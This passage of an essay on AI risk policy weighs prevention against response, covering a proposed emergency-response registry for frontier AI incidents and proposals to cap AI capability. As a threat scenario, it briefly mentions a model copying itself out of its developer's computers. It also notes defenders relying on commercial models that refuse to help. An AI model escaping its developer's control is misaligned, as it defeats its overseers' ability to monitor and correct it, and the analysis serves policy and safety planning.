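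Wildavsky supported prevention in some cases. He said in the interview that it is right when people know what will happen and have a remedy that isn't worse than the disease, as with many public health measures. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described another case in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

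These principles conflict for advanced AI. Nobody can predict exactly how it will go wrong, which favours resilience, but some failures might be irreversible, which favours anticipation. Katzman's advice doesn't resolve this conflict. He recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic, and thinks a general ability to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. But if an unfamiliar technology could destroy our ability to respond, that ability can't replace prevention.

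### The coordination gap

This debate now concerns frontier AI safety policies, in which leading AI companies describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies rely too heavily on prevention. Companies commit to withholding a model until it has the required safeguards, but say little about how companies, governments and others would work together if the safeguards failed.

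Mengesha gives examples of incidents that the policies don't clearly cover. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes. A model might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself, so nobody would know how dangerous it was. In either case, people at different organisations might not discuss what to do until the emergency was under way.

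Mengesha accepts that prevention still does the most to reduce existential risk in expectation, but argues that additional effort would achieve most in preparing to respond when prevention fails. Even if prevention works 99% of the time, some failures will get through, and a response that hardly exists should take little effort to improve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument about halvings uses the same reasoning. However, Mengesha doesn't estimate what either kind of effort costs or achieves, so the case for more preparation is plausible but doesn't show how much more is needed.

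Companies have little incentive to close the gap themselves because most of the benefit would go to others. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when people didn't know how much was enough.

To help with this, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry:

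1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that says what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show where the scenarios and plans need to change.

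Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also have to put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear accidents, so countries don't have to agree on terms during a crisis. But these systems grew out of decades of experience that AI regulators don't have. Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations still lags behind their formal commitments.

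Such a registry might have improved the response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to link the attack to its own agents. An agreed way to ask every large developer to check its agents might have saved several days. Comparing plans might also have revealed that defenders were relying on commercial models that would refuse to help. But a registry would not have led OpenAI's staff to understand the warning signs they had noticed in May.

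The registry could also make people overconfident. Mengesha warns that organisations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Regular drills would help expose empty plans, but they would be less useful for a disaster unlike any of the scenarios.

### When avoidance comes first

People who consider the worst AI risks irreversible object to this emphasis on response. In the model's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares think that U is enormous and that current methods can't bring the probability of failure close to zero, as in the last row of the table.

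Avoidance is the remaining option, but it does not require giving up the whole technology. A limit on capability would let people keep using systems whose failures they can survive while avoiding those whose failures they might not survive.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to enforce such a limit. The United States and China would lead a group of countries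 that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, tracked AI chips to check compliance, and prohibited research that could lead to superintelligence.

Extending the earlier example shows when a limit is worthwhile. Suppose a weaker AI system brings £40 million in benefits and has no irreducible loss, so its total cost is £3.3 million. A stronger one brings £80 million but has the £53.3 million cost in the last row of the table. The weaker system is the better choice, with a net benefit of about £37 million compared with £27 million. If research then lowered the smallest achievable probability of failure from 5% to 1%, the stronger system's cost would fall to £13.3 million and its net benefit would rise to about £67 million. A temporary limit would therefore be worthwhile if the research succeeded before the delay had cost too much.

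The example favours capability limits by assuming that a single decision-maker controls both systems. If one country accepts a limit and another builds the stronger system anyway, the first gives up the benefits and may still suffer the loss. Scher and colleagues therefore make verification a central part of their agreement, but they concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

A limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, after three years a fixed limit allows systems that would once have needed eight times as much. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that makes training more efficient, and some of that research also makes ordinary, useful AI cheaper. Wildavsky's objection applies here, because the people who would have benefited from that research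 may never know what they lost.
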